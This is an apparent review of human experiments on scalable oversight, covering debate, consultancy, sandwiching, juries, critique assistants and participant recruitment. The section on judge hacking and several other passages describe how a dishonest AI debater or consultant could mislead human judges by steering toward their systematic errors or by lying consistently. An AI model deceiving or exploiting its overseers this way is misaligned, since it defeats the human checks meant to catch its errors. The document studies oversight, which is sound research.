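| Debaters' advantage | A hidden story | Web sources to cite | A strong model against lay judges |
| Sessions per judge | Many, over several months | About 7 consultancies, then 9 debates | One |
| Judges' prior beliefs | Almost none about the story | General views on COVID-19 | Measured for the topic and the question |
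| Order of arguments | Opening speeches written at once | Debater A, then debater B | Written at once, shown in both orders |
| Main comparison | Consultancy | Consultancy | The judge's own earlier answer |

Among the 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched from right to wrong. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, with 16 switching to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. The significant result (*p* = 0.028) is for the change within the debate group, not the difference between the two groups.

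Consultancy still raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on the 100-point scale. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy also rose.

The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Participants in two other conditions also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, so the study measured the same effect three times. The other two gains were 11 and 4 points. Across all three groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from about 48% to 59%. Ten points is a more reasonable estimate, and it is not far from the seven that Rahman and colleagues found.

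Prior beliefs mattered much more here than in the COVID-19 study. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 20% to 44% among erroneous judges and from 62% to 70% among grounded judges. Debate corrected many mistaken people, but erroneous judges, who started with the false general belief, were still wrong more often than right. They also had more room to improve, and neither group's gain is statistically significant on its own.

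Another condition tested whether the benefit extended beyond the question debated. For example, after reading about American policy in the 1970s, a participant might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The researchers note that this is close to the 57.6% in the main debate condition and suggest that the benefit carries over. But the interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

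Some of the design choices may have made debate look better than it is. The researchers required each debater to stay consistent with the general statement on its side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position. The debater on the false side of the 1970s question therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed. In one transcript it argues, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A dishonest debater free to choose its own argument would surely have avoided mentioning Concorde.

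Consultancy also differed from debate in more than the missing opponent, because consultancy judges chatted with their adviser while debate judges read a finished transcript and couldn't ask questions. If talking to a persuasive model makes people easier to mislead, some of the difference in results comes from the conversation. The researchers also ran the conditions as five experiments with different average pay, so the groups weren't necessarily alike, and the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group.

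The study's ground truth is also a weak point. One of the general statements it labels "true" is that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs. A well-informed participant might reject this as an exaggeration, and the study would count that answer as wrong.

Judges' confidence ratings helped identify which answers were more likely to be right. In a combined sample of debate judges, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the cut-off to 85 improved accuracy by only one percentage point and kept just 28% of the answers. A supervisor could accept the confident verdicts and check the rest further, although 74% accuracy is still far from reliable.

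### What debate should have to beat

Consultancy is the usual baseline, but its accuracy depends on which side the consultant is randomly assigned to argue. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges in consultancy averaged 60% accuracy. The session counts imply that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when it argued for the falsehood. The average is near 60% because the experimenters had the consultant lie in about half the sessions.

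If the adviser had chosen its own answer and been right 90% of the time, and the judges had responded in the same way, their accuracy would have been about 79%, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. An adviser would need to be right only about 70% of the time to match debate.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that beating the baseline means only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. The paper credits this point to Kenton and colleagues.

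The obvious alternatives also have problems. One is to compare debate with a judge who gets no help, but if the debaters can quote a hidden text, the judge in a debate has more information. Another is open consultancy, where the adviser picks its own side, but the result then depends mostly on how honest current models are. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues describe an extreme case, an imaginary protocol in which the judge believes whatever the AI system says. With today's models, it would produce very accurate judges even though it involves no oversight.

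They propose measuring how much an AI system gains by telling the truth. Their *agent score difference* is

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after the system has argued for that instead. If a judge believes a truthful adviser with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. A judge who believes everybody gives both advisers the same high probability, so the difference is zero. In a debate between equal debaters who write at the same time, both probabilities come from the same transcript and must add up to one, so the measure depends only on the probability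 that the judge gives to the true answer.

Rahman and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this calculation, using the share of verdicts each side won instead of stated probabilities. In the row with no adviser, the system earns its reward by agreeing with the judge's first answer.

| Arrangement | Judge sides with truth-teller | Judge sides with liar | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
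| No adviser | 61% | 39% | 0.46 |
| Consultancy | 84% | 63% | 0.29 |
| Debate | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |

On this measure, debate does much better than consultancy, and consultancy does worse than no adviser. Training a system on these consultancy verdicts would reward honesty less than training it to agree with what people already thought. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues got the same ordering in a small test with 100 mathematics questions and a language model as the judge. In their test, consultancy also did worse than a single one-sided argument that the judge couldn't question. If people respond in the same way, the interactive consultancy in Carro and colleagues' study was a particularly weak baseline for debate.

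So the accuracy comparison between debate and consultancy deserves less weight than it usually gets, while the case for debate as a training method looks somewhat better. Both conclusions still depend on sessions in which the debate judges were more careful and experienced than the consultancy judges.

### Judge hacking and juries

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of judge hacking, because debaters choose what to argue about. A dishonest debater who can always steer the discussion to claims the judge gets wrong will win every time, even if those claims are rare.

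Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI argued in a 2026 talk, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, that debate is open to this kind of exploitation whenever a judge's errors are systematic. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes the same argument and calls for solutions. Voudouris suggested replacing the single judge with a jury as a partial fix.

A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes that jurors decide independently, gives a larger effect for five people than for three. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

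10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The jury is right about 68% of the time, eight points better than one juror. If each juror has only a 40% chance of being right, the jury is right about 32% of the time, eight points worse than one juror.

Real jurors don't have the same chance of being right on every question. Suppose each is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions, and 20% of the time on the remaining fifth, where most people share a misconception. The average is still 60%, and a jury of five still gets about 68% right overall. But while the jury does better than a single juror on the ordinary questions (84% against 70%), it does worse on the misleading ones (6% against 20%). The overall figure doesn't show this drop, and a debater who learns to steer towards the misleading questions will beat the jury even more reliably than it beat a single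 judge.

*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. For *K* judges who each err with probability *ε*, and whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the panel's error rate is

*ε*(1 − *ε*)[1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*] / *K*

If five judges' verdicts are uncorrelated, averaging them cuts the variance to a fifth of one judge's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to three-fifths, about what 1.7 independent judges would give, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't fall at all.

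Carro and colleagues provide the first substantial data on people in this role, though they didn't convene any voting juries. They took judges who had read the same debate separately and sorted them into 72 groups of three after the fact. They then counted votes, either equally or weighted by each judge's confidence. The single-judge figures below combine the three conditions that supplied the judges:

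| Who decides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 48% | 59% |
| Majority of three | 43% | 62.5% |
| Three judges, weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |
| Majority of three, most of them grounded | 67% | 83% |
| Majority of three, most of them erroneous | 19% | 42% |

The groups' majority verdicts improved by 19 points, the largest gain in the study, but most of that gain came from the debate, since the groups' individual members improved by 13 points. Part of the remaining difference arose because majority voting lowered accuracy before the debate, as the jury theorem predicts when judges are right less than half the time. Final accuracy is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the majority beat a single judge by about four points, almost exactly what the formula for three independent judges predicts. With only 72 groups, the margin of error is about 11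 points either way, so the result doesn't rule out that judges shared many errors.

The last two rows are closer to the problem the theory predicts. After a debate, grounded judges were right about 70% of the time on their own, and groups with a grounded majority were right 83% of the time. Erroneous judges were right about 44% of the time on their own, and groups with an erroneous majority were right 42% of the time, so voting helped only when most of the group was already likely to be right. Carro and colleagues had equal numbers of both kinds of group, but a company that recruits its overseers from one profession or country may not, and it may not know which kind it has.

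Discussion was less useful than voting. In one condition, two to four people who had read the same debate talked in an online chat for three to ten minutes, while a researcher posted neutral prompts to encourage everyone to participate. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another condition, each participant discussed the debate with two language models assigned to opposite answers. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not a significant change, and confidence rose again. It seems sensible to collect a panel's votes before any discussion.

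None of the debaters in this study had trained against these judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned, so it couldn't search for claims that a particular jury would judge wrongly. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the average debate, whereas the theory of judge hacking is about the worst debate a debater can reach.

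## Experiments in which people check a model's own answers

In a consultancy, the experimenters choose which answer the consultant defends, and a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only half the time. Outside the laboratory, people usually see the answer a model really gives and have to decide whether to trust it. If the model is right 90% of the time, someone who always believes it will also be right 90% of the time, without having checked anything.

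### Sandwiching

These experiments need participants who know less than the model and a way to score them. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a design called *sandwiching* that provides both. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group tries to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and researchers compare the results with the experts' judgements. In one of Cotra's examples, people who can't code supervise a model that writes short programs. In another, people with only a dictionary supervise translations from a language they don't speak. A method that works for the less capable group might also work on tasks where no experts exist.

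Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first trial of the idea at the AI company Anthropic. They simplified it by having participants chat with a finished model instead of training it, and by using an answer key in place of the experts. Some participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school, university and professional subjects. Others had five minutes to answer a QuALITY question about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which was too long to read in that time. All the questions were multiple choice with four options. The model was a chatbot with 52 billion parameters, far weaker than today's.

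| Who answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| The model, with the best prompting tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored much higher than people or the model alone, even though the participants had no special method beyond asking questions. But these figures come from eight people. The study began with ten, five for each task, and the researchers removed the best performer from each group because that person had outscored the model without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). Including those two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The removal is defensible because sandwiching requires participants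 who know less than the model, but it makes cases where the model's help was useless harder to see.

Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody supervising a real system could do. This seems to have mattered little, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves. It is more worrying that the group was wrong on 19% of the 84 MMLU questions where its combined vote reached the highest possible confidence.

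### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

Bowman and colleagues' participants described asking the model for definitions before showing it the question, putting each option to it as a separate true-or-false question, and wiping its memory between attempts to see whether it would contradict itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, suggest a simpler explanation than these careful techniques for at least part of the gain on MMLU: people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

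This strategy can beat both the person and the model, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a person knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses among four options on the others. Their unaided accuracy is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/4

Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 57.2% unaided, which gives a *k* of about 0.43. Now let the same person copy the model whenever they don't know. If the model has the same accuracy *m* on the questions they know and the ones they don't, their accuracy becomes

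*k* + (1 − *k*)*m* = 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The participants actually scored 75.4%, though a match that close to the prediction is partly luck. Questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, which would lower the prediction, while a good conversation can draw better answers from the model than a direct question, which would raise it. Still, the calculation shows that participants could gain 18 points without anyone catching a mistake by examining the model's reasoning.

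The gain over the model alone is *k*(1 − *m*), so it shrinks as models improve. The same person would add about two percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time. If the person has no knowledge that the model lacks, the person adds nothing.

Recchia and colleagues looked for traces of this strategy in the original transcripts. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one (*p* = 0.013), and they did best on questions where they sent no messages at all. A second dataset, which Bowman and colleagues had collected with a stronger model, had the same pattern. Long conversations don't necessarily cause mistakes, because people talk longer about hard questions whether they are checking the model carefully or floundering. The transcripts therefore fit the know-or-defer explanation but don't rule out that participants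 did some real checking.

On QuALITY, the length of the conversation made no difference, and the strategy would have been little use because participants hadn't read the stories. They could, however, ask the model for a quotation and then search the text for it. Because this let them check the model's claims against the source, the QuALITY result is better evidence for oversight than the MMLU result. This kind of check is only possible when people have access to the source.

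### An experiment without prior knowledge to fall back on

Recchia and colleagues' first study used questions that few participants could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, talked to GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave their probabilities again. They weren't allowed to look anything up. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. They chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, answered exactly three of each person's four correctly.

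The study used a two-by-two design, randomly assigning participants to one of four combinations of two changes. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, a sort of one-round debate. Separately, half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI system that imitated their questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect, and nobody's transcripts produced the required improvement, although one person's came within a fraction of a point.

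Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done better by copying it every time (*p* = 0.007). Their prior knowledge could have added little to the model's score. On questions with two options, 55% accuracy implies that they knew about one answer in ten. Even if they had used that knowledge perfectly and copied the model on everything else, they would have reached only 77.5%. They also couldn't reliably tell which answers they knew, since they were right just 60% of the time when they claimed to be doing better than guessing.

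Participants' overall accuracy of 71% averages cases where the model's original answer was right with cases where it was wrong. They reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong (38%), so they must have been right in about 82% of the others. They therefore corrected 72 errors and introduced roughly 100 new ones.

People caught even fewer mistakes than the 72 corrections suggest. Recchia and colleagues read all of these conversations and found that in 20 of them GPT-3.5 had switched to arguing for the right answer. Six participants had learned nothing useful, four seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one already knew the answer and one cheated. In the other 40 cases, participants drew out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Those 40 are about one in five of the model's errors, and a model that lied consistently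 would produce fewer contradictions for people to find.

### What preregistration did for the study

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, exclusion rules and planned analyses before collecting the data. For this study, Recchia and colleagues listed eight predictions and stated which statistical result would count as support for each. They predicted that people would become more accurate after talking to the model, and accuracy did rise, from 55% to 71%. They also predicted that people would end up more accurate than the model, which didn't happen. If they hadn't registered the second prediction, they could easily have presented the rise as the main result.

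The researchers committed in advance to replacing anyone who averaged under two minutes a question or got more than three comprehension checks wrong. Both exclusion rules concern effort, so they can't be used to select people whose results fit the hypothesis. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports similar exclusions: 14 people who failed an attention check, two who answered in under five seconds on average, and one who admitted consulting outside sources. Bowman and colleagues removed two people for scoring too well, which is more open to suspicion even if their reason was sensible. They could have avoided the problem by screening people on separate questions beforehand and stating the cut-off.

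Recchia and colleagues still had to change their plan. They had specified most of their statistical models incorrectly, and some models failed to converge. They had also meant to recruit people who had taken an earlier reasoning test, but too few came back, so they opened the study to others. They list these changes in an appendix, where readers can judge whether any could have affected the results.

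Preregistration also helps readers judge the study's most hopeful finding. When the model was wrong, participants who had read arguments for both sides were more accurate than those who hadn't (*p* < 0.001). This comparison wasn't preregistered, and it used only about 96 answers from each group. The preregistered test of whether the arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones found no significant effect (*p* = 0.48).

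The arguments made people less inclined to follow the model in general. Participants who had read them raised their odds on the model's preferred answer about threefold, while the others raised theirs about fivefold. General scepticism would help when the model is wrong and hurt when it is right, but here it did not obviously reduce accuracy. Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, and the planned test found no significant difference in how much the two groups improved. The result deserves a separate study with many more wrong answers.

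### How much checking has to achieve

The first study's arithmetic applies to any experiment of this type. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that people keep, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that they correct. Their accuracy is

*mr* + (1 − *m*)*c*

Always deferring gives *m*. Checking beats deferring only if the errors people fix outnumber the ones they introduce, which means

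*c* / (1 − *r*) > *m* / (1 − *m*)

To avoid lowering the accuracy of a model that is right 75% of the time, people must be at least three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 90% accuracy they must be nine times as likely, and at 99%, ninety-nine times. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study were about twice as likely. The same behaviour would have improved on the answers of a model with 60% accuracy, and a researcher who used such a model could have reported that oversight works.

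People can also do worse by trusting a model too little. In the lie-detection experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people who saw the predictions of a 90%-accurate model were right only 76% of the time, because they overruled the model despite having information about its accuracy and confidence. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, in which combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help where the people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better, which is the case that matters for scalable oversight.

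An experiment on checking needs a pure-deference baseline, which is the score people would get by accepting every answer. This equals the model's own accuracy. The experiment also needs separate results for right and wrong answers. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, and a new method doubles the share of its wrong answers that people catch, from 20% to 40%. Overall accuracy rises by only one point, which most studies would miss, even though the improvement in catching errors could be the experiment's most important result for safety.

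Getting enough wrong answers is difficult. Consultancy solves this by making half the answers wrong, but people who expect to hear a lie half the time may behave differently from people who expect a competent assistant. Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing new methods with open consultancy. In the 2026 version of *Confirmation Bias*, published at the AI conference AAAI, they say they know of no public test in which a scalable oversight method beat open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. An honest model does well in open consultancy even with little real oversight, so reporting results for wrong answers separately matters here too.

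### When research makes people surer of a wrong answer

Lack of time and evidence might explain the poor results of the first study. Its participants spent about seven minutes on each question and had no source except the model. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers through Upwork to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, at $17.50 a question. The topics were the same, except that the Lojban questions tested translation instead of grammar.

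Each participant gave a probability for each possible answer, read a fixed answer from GPT-4 with its reasoning, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Because its answer was fixed, it couldn't change halfway through as GPT-3.5's had. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also got six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up.

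The suggestions didn't help. People were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without, while copying GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 participants, the suggestions were associated with slightly worse results (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). The difference disappeared among the remaining 39, who had revised instructions and earned $15 extra for each right answer. The money or the smaller sample could explain this.

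Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 points for people who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Perhaps seeing the AI's answers moved both weak and strong researchers closer to the AI's own score of 75%. The ten weren't part of the random assignment, so this is only a hint, but a follow-up study would cost little.

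On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, reading its answer made people more confident in it, and researching the question then made them more confident still. One participant, who had struggled to follow a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation.

That reasoning can be sound in a single case. Suppose a quarter of the AI's answers are wrong, and 20 minutes of research turns up a contradiction for 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. A person who finds no contradiction should raise their confidence in the answer from 75% to 82%, even if it is wrong. But a person who finds one should drop to 43%, so average confidence across all the wrong answers should fall to about 66%. It should fall somewhat whatever the figures, provided that people weigh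 their evidence correctly. Recchia and colleagues' participants instead became more confident in wrong answers on average, so they must have given too much weight to a fruitless search or to weak signs of agreement. With only 12 wrong answers, a few questions with misleading search results could account for much of the rise.

### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Recchia and colleagues discuss two biases that could produce this result. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour evidence for whatever one already believes, wherever the belief came from. Automation bias might lead a person to do only cursory research because the computer has already given an answer, while confirmation bias might lead someone who researches for the full 20 minutes to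 notice mainly the pages that support what they already believe.

Automation bias and confirmation bias need different remedies. Hiding the source of an answer might reduce automation bias, but it would not reduce confirmation bias once a person had accepted the answer. Asking people to argue for the opposite conclusion is an old remedy for confirmation bias, which is why participants in the first study saw arguments on both sides.

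The second study partly separates automation bias from confirmation bias by asking people for probabilities three times. The change between the first and second answers measures how far people move towards the AI's answer before they have checked anything. The change between the second and third measures how they respond to new evidence. Recchia and colleagues attribute this second change to confirmation bias, but automation bias could also cause it, since the belief people were confirming came from the AI.

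No study seems to have been designed to distinguish automation bias from confirmation bias. A study could show everyone the same answers with the same stated track record, but tell a random half that the answers came from a human specialist and the rest that they came from an AI. It could also randomize whether people see the answer before or after doing their own research. If people defer more to the "AI" answers than to the "specialist" ones, that is automation bias. If seeing the answer first distorts participants' research equally under both labels, that is confirmation bias. Researchers would have to tell participants about the false labels afterwards.

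Hiding the model's answer may not be enough in practice. Recchia and colleagues point out that overseers can often guess what a model would say, a problem they call *implicit consultancy*. For example, someone checking whether a model is honest about its goals already knows that it will claim to be, and may believe it because the model is so competent at everything else. To simulate this bias, the researchers suggest testing oversight methods on judges who have seen the model's answer first.

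### Giving raters help instead of answers

Another line of work tries to make checking easier with an AI assistant that writes critiques. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues studied models that criticise their own output, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in code written by a language model. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone, so they too didn't beat the deference baseline. Critics that report more problems also tend to invent more of them.

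AISI's research agenda includes the question of whether people ignore such assistance or follow it slavishly. A team at Google DeepMind has the most detailed answer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues described the project in a 2024 post, and Jain and colleagues published the full experiments a year later. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The team used answers from high-quality human raters as ground truth for 1,918 sentences. An AI fact-checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of them correctly, while people recruited through Prolific judged about 75.1% correctly.

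The team asked people to check only the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was least confident. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement between runs as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and a majority vote of people 71.3%. Giving people only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is know-or-defer in reverse, with the AI answering when it is confident and deferring to people when it isn't. It works as long as the AI's confidence is honest and well calibrated. The team also chose the 62% cut-off on the same data they used to report the result, so the method may do a little worse on new sentences.

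They then tested which kind of help improved people's judgements of the difficult sentences. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One group had no help, and the others saw some combination of the fact-checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. People who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help (*p* = 0.023). No other combination produced a significant improvement.

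People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did very well when the AI was right, reaching 86% in one version, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. People who saw only quotations were more accurate than the unaided group when the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and slightly more accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%, not a significant difference).

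Those figures also show why the comparison needs an unaided group. Unaided people did about ten points worse on the sentences the AI got wrong than on the others, because those sentences were harder. Researchers who tested only assisted people would have attributed that difference to the assistant.

One group read two arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't. This one-round debate didn't mislead people when the AI was wrong, but it also didn't help them when the AI was right. Raters had twice as much to read as in the next longest version and may have ignored the arguments. The model also wasn't trained to argue both sides, so the result is weak evidence about how better debates would work.

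*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar split on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers helped them a lot when the model was right, but not meaningfully when it was wrong. Having people instead answer smaller sub-questions, without seeing the model's answers, was 25 points less accurate when the model was right and not significantly different when it was wrong. In this study, hiding the answers lost most of the benefit without clearly helping people catch errors. Quotations may work better because they give people something to check against.

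Jain and colleagues got their best overall result, 91.3%, by sending the difficult sentences to people who had the quotations and combining their votes. They compared this with the 89.3% that unaided people got at the start of the project. But many of the raters had practised on earlier rounds before the 91.3% result, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the improvement.

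A later round supports that suspicion. Unaided raters' accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult ones. Showing practised raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than giving them no help (*p* = 0.004). A company that tests an assistant on newcomers and then gives it to experienced staff could make their judgements worse, and would only find out by comparing them with a group working unaided at the same time.

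## Recruiting, screening and protecting participants

Newcomers and experienced raters can respond to the same assistant in opposite ways, so a team has to decide which population its participants should represent before recruiting. The most common choice is crowdworkers from websites such as Prolific or Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Teams have also used students and individually hired freelancers. Another option is professional annotators, who rate AI outputs for a living.

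| Pool | Cost | Expertise | Turnover | Whom they can stand for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | About £10–20 an hour, plus platform fees | Little on most topics | High, and many take part only once | Lay people meeting a method for the first time |
| Students | Usually an hourly wage | Quick to learn a protocol, rarely experts | They leave within a few years | Trained judges without specialist knowledge |
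| Hired freelancers and specialists | Hundreds of dollars each for a study lasting weeks | Whatever the team selects for | Low over a few weeks | Careful overseers with time to research, or experts |
| Professional annotators | Contract rates | Practised at rating, sometimes in one subject | Often low enough for experience to build up | The people who supply real training feedback |

Recchia and colleagues used two of these pools. The 192 Prolific participants in their first study each received £18.16 for four questions, a tutorial and some reasoning tests, or about £3,500 in total. The 106 Upwork freelancers in the second received at least $840 each for 48 questions, or about $89,000 in total. The higher pay covered about 20 minutes of research per question and a screen recording of each session, but neither group did better than it would have by copying the model.

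The team chose freelancers who had completed a miniature version of the task on time and cooperatively, and who weren't experts in law, surgery or Lojban. Experts helped to write the questions and checked the answers, which is the division of labour that sandwiching requires.

Students can practise for months, as the debaters at New York University did, but they may not behave like online participants. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, piloted a survey on 88 student volunteers and told a random subset to use a language model. Online participants often browsed other websites during the survey, but the students, who took it in person, didn't. The difference may be due to the setting rather than to their being students, but in either case a procedure that works in a supervised room can fail online.

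Professional annotators are the natural participants for a company that wants to improve its own training data, but their experience makes them poor substitutes for lay people.

### One recruitment, step by step

For their Prolific study, Recchia and colleagues originally wanted UK users who had no professional experience in medicine or law, didn't know Lojban, and had already taken a reasoning test. They also required an approval rate of at least 97%. The approval rate is the share of a person's past submissions that researchers accepted, so it measures reliability more than ability.

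In a 20-person pilot, too few people came back after the reasoning test, so the team switched to a preregistered fallback. Any UK user with a 97% approval rate and a computer could take part, except those from the pilot, and the team moved the reasoning tests to the end of the study. The fallback removed the filter on medical and legal experience, but this probably mattered little because participants' unaided answers were only slightly better than guesses.

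Participants then spent about 18 minutes on a tutorial. They practised expressing uncertainty on the scale by giving probabilities for a bag of eight balls marked A and two marked B. A similar exercise would also have helped with the confusing confidence scale in the COVID-19 study.

Participants answered comprehension questions partway through the instructions, including one about whether the assistant was right half the time, most of the time or always. This question catches people who skip the text and ensures that everyone starts with the same idea of how far to trust the assistant. Without it, differences in how much participants deferred to the assistant might only reflect who had read the instructions.

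The team told participants that they could spend more than ten minutes on a question and might want to move on after fifteen. They didn't say how many questions there would be, which makes it harder for participants to plan to finish quickly. The minimum average of two minutes per question was far below the median of about seven, so it could remove only people who had barely engaged.

The £18.16 covered a little over an hour of work. A flat fee rewards people for finishing quickly, so teams often add a bonus for good answers. The £6 bonus in this study had no detectable effect, but the second wave of freelancers could earn bonuses of up to $675. A bonus that large also gives people a reason to cheat, so it would have been risky without the screen recordings.

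The team replaced anyone who broke the time rule or failed too many comprehension questions. Replacing participants keeps the sample large enough, but the groups may no longer be comparable. People who read arguments for both sides answered an extra comprehension question, which gave them slightly more chances to fail. If one condition removes more careless people than another, its remaining participants will do better for reasons unrelated to the method. Reporting exclusions separately for each condition would let readers check for this.

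Drop-out is a bigger problem in longer studies. Recchia and colleagues planned for 70 freelancers in their first wave, but 67 finished. At least one freelancer delegated the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. The analysis treats each set of 48 answers as one person's work, so forbidding delegation would have been better.

Carro and colleagues set a lower approval threshold of 95% and required English as a first language. Their attention check asked about an uncontroversial detail of the topic to avoid hinting at the right answer. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They excluded some for failing the check or finishing too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the numbers of judges with true and false beliefs. Random removal doesn't favour either side of a comparison, but it means the sample no longer shows how common each belief is.

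The judges in the COVID-19 study were screened much more heavily. Rahman and colleagues started with 39,736 eligible Prolific users, surveyed 650, shortlisted 158 for clear and consistent answers and demographic balance, and ended up with 68. The survey cost $1,973, a quarter of which was platform fees, or about $29 per final judge. That is cheap, but the 68 were the most careful tenth of those surveyed, so their results may not apply to the sceptics who gave muddled answers.

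### Participants who use chatbots

Most of these rules are meant to catch people who click without reading. Someone who pastes the question into a chatbot can pass many of them.

In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts and gave them no instructions about AI (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They trained a classifier to tell machine-written summaries from human ones written before such tools existed. It labelled 55% of summaries as synthetic when the worker had copied text, and 9% otherwise. Since 53% had copied text, about a third of the summaries were probably synthetic. Summarising is tedious for people and easy for a language model, so this share is probably higher than in studies that only ask people to choose an answer.

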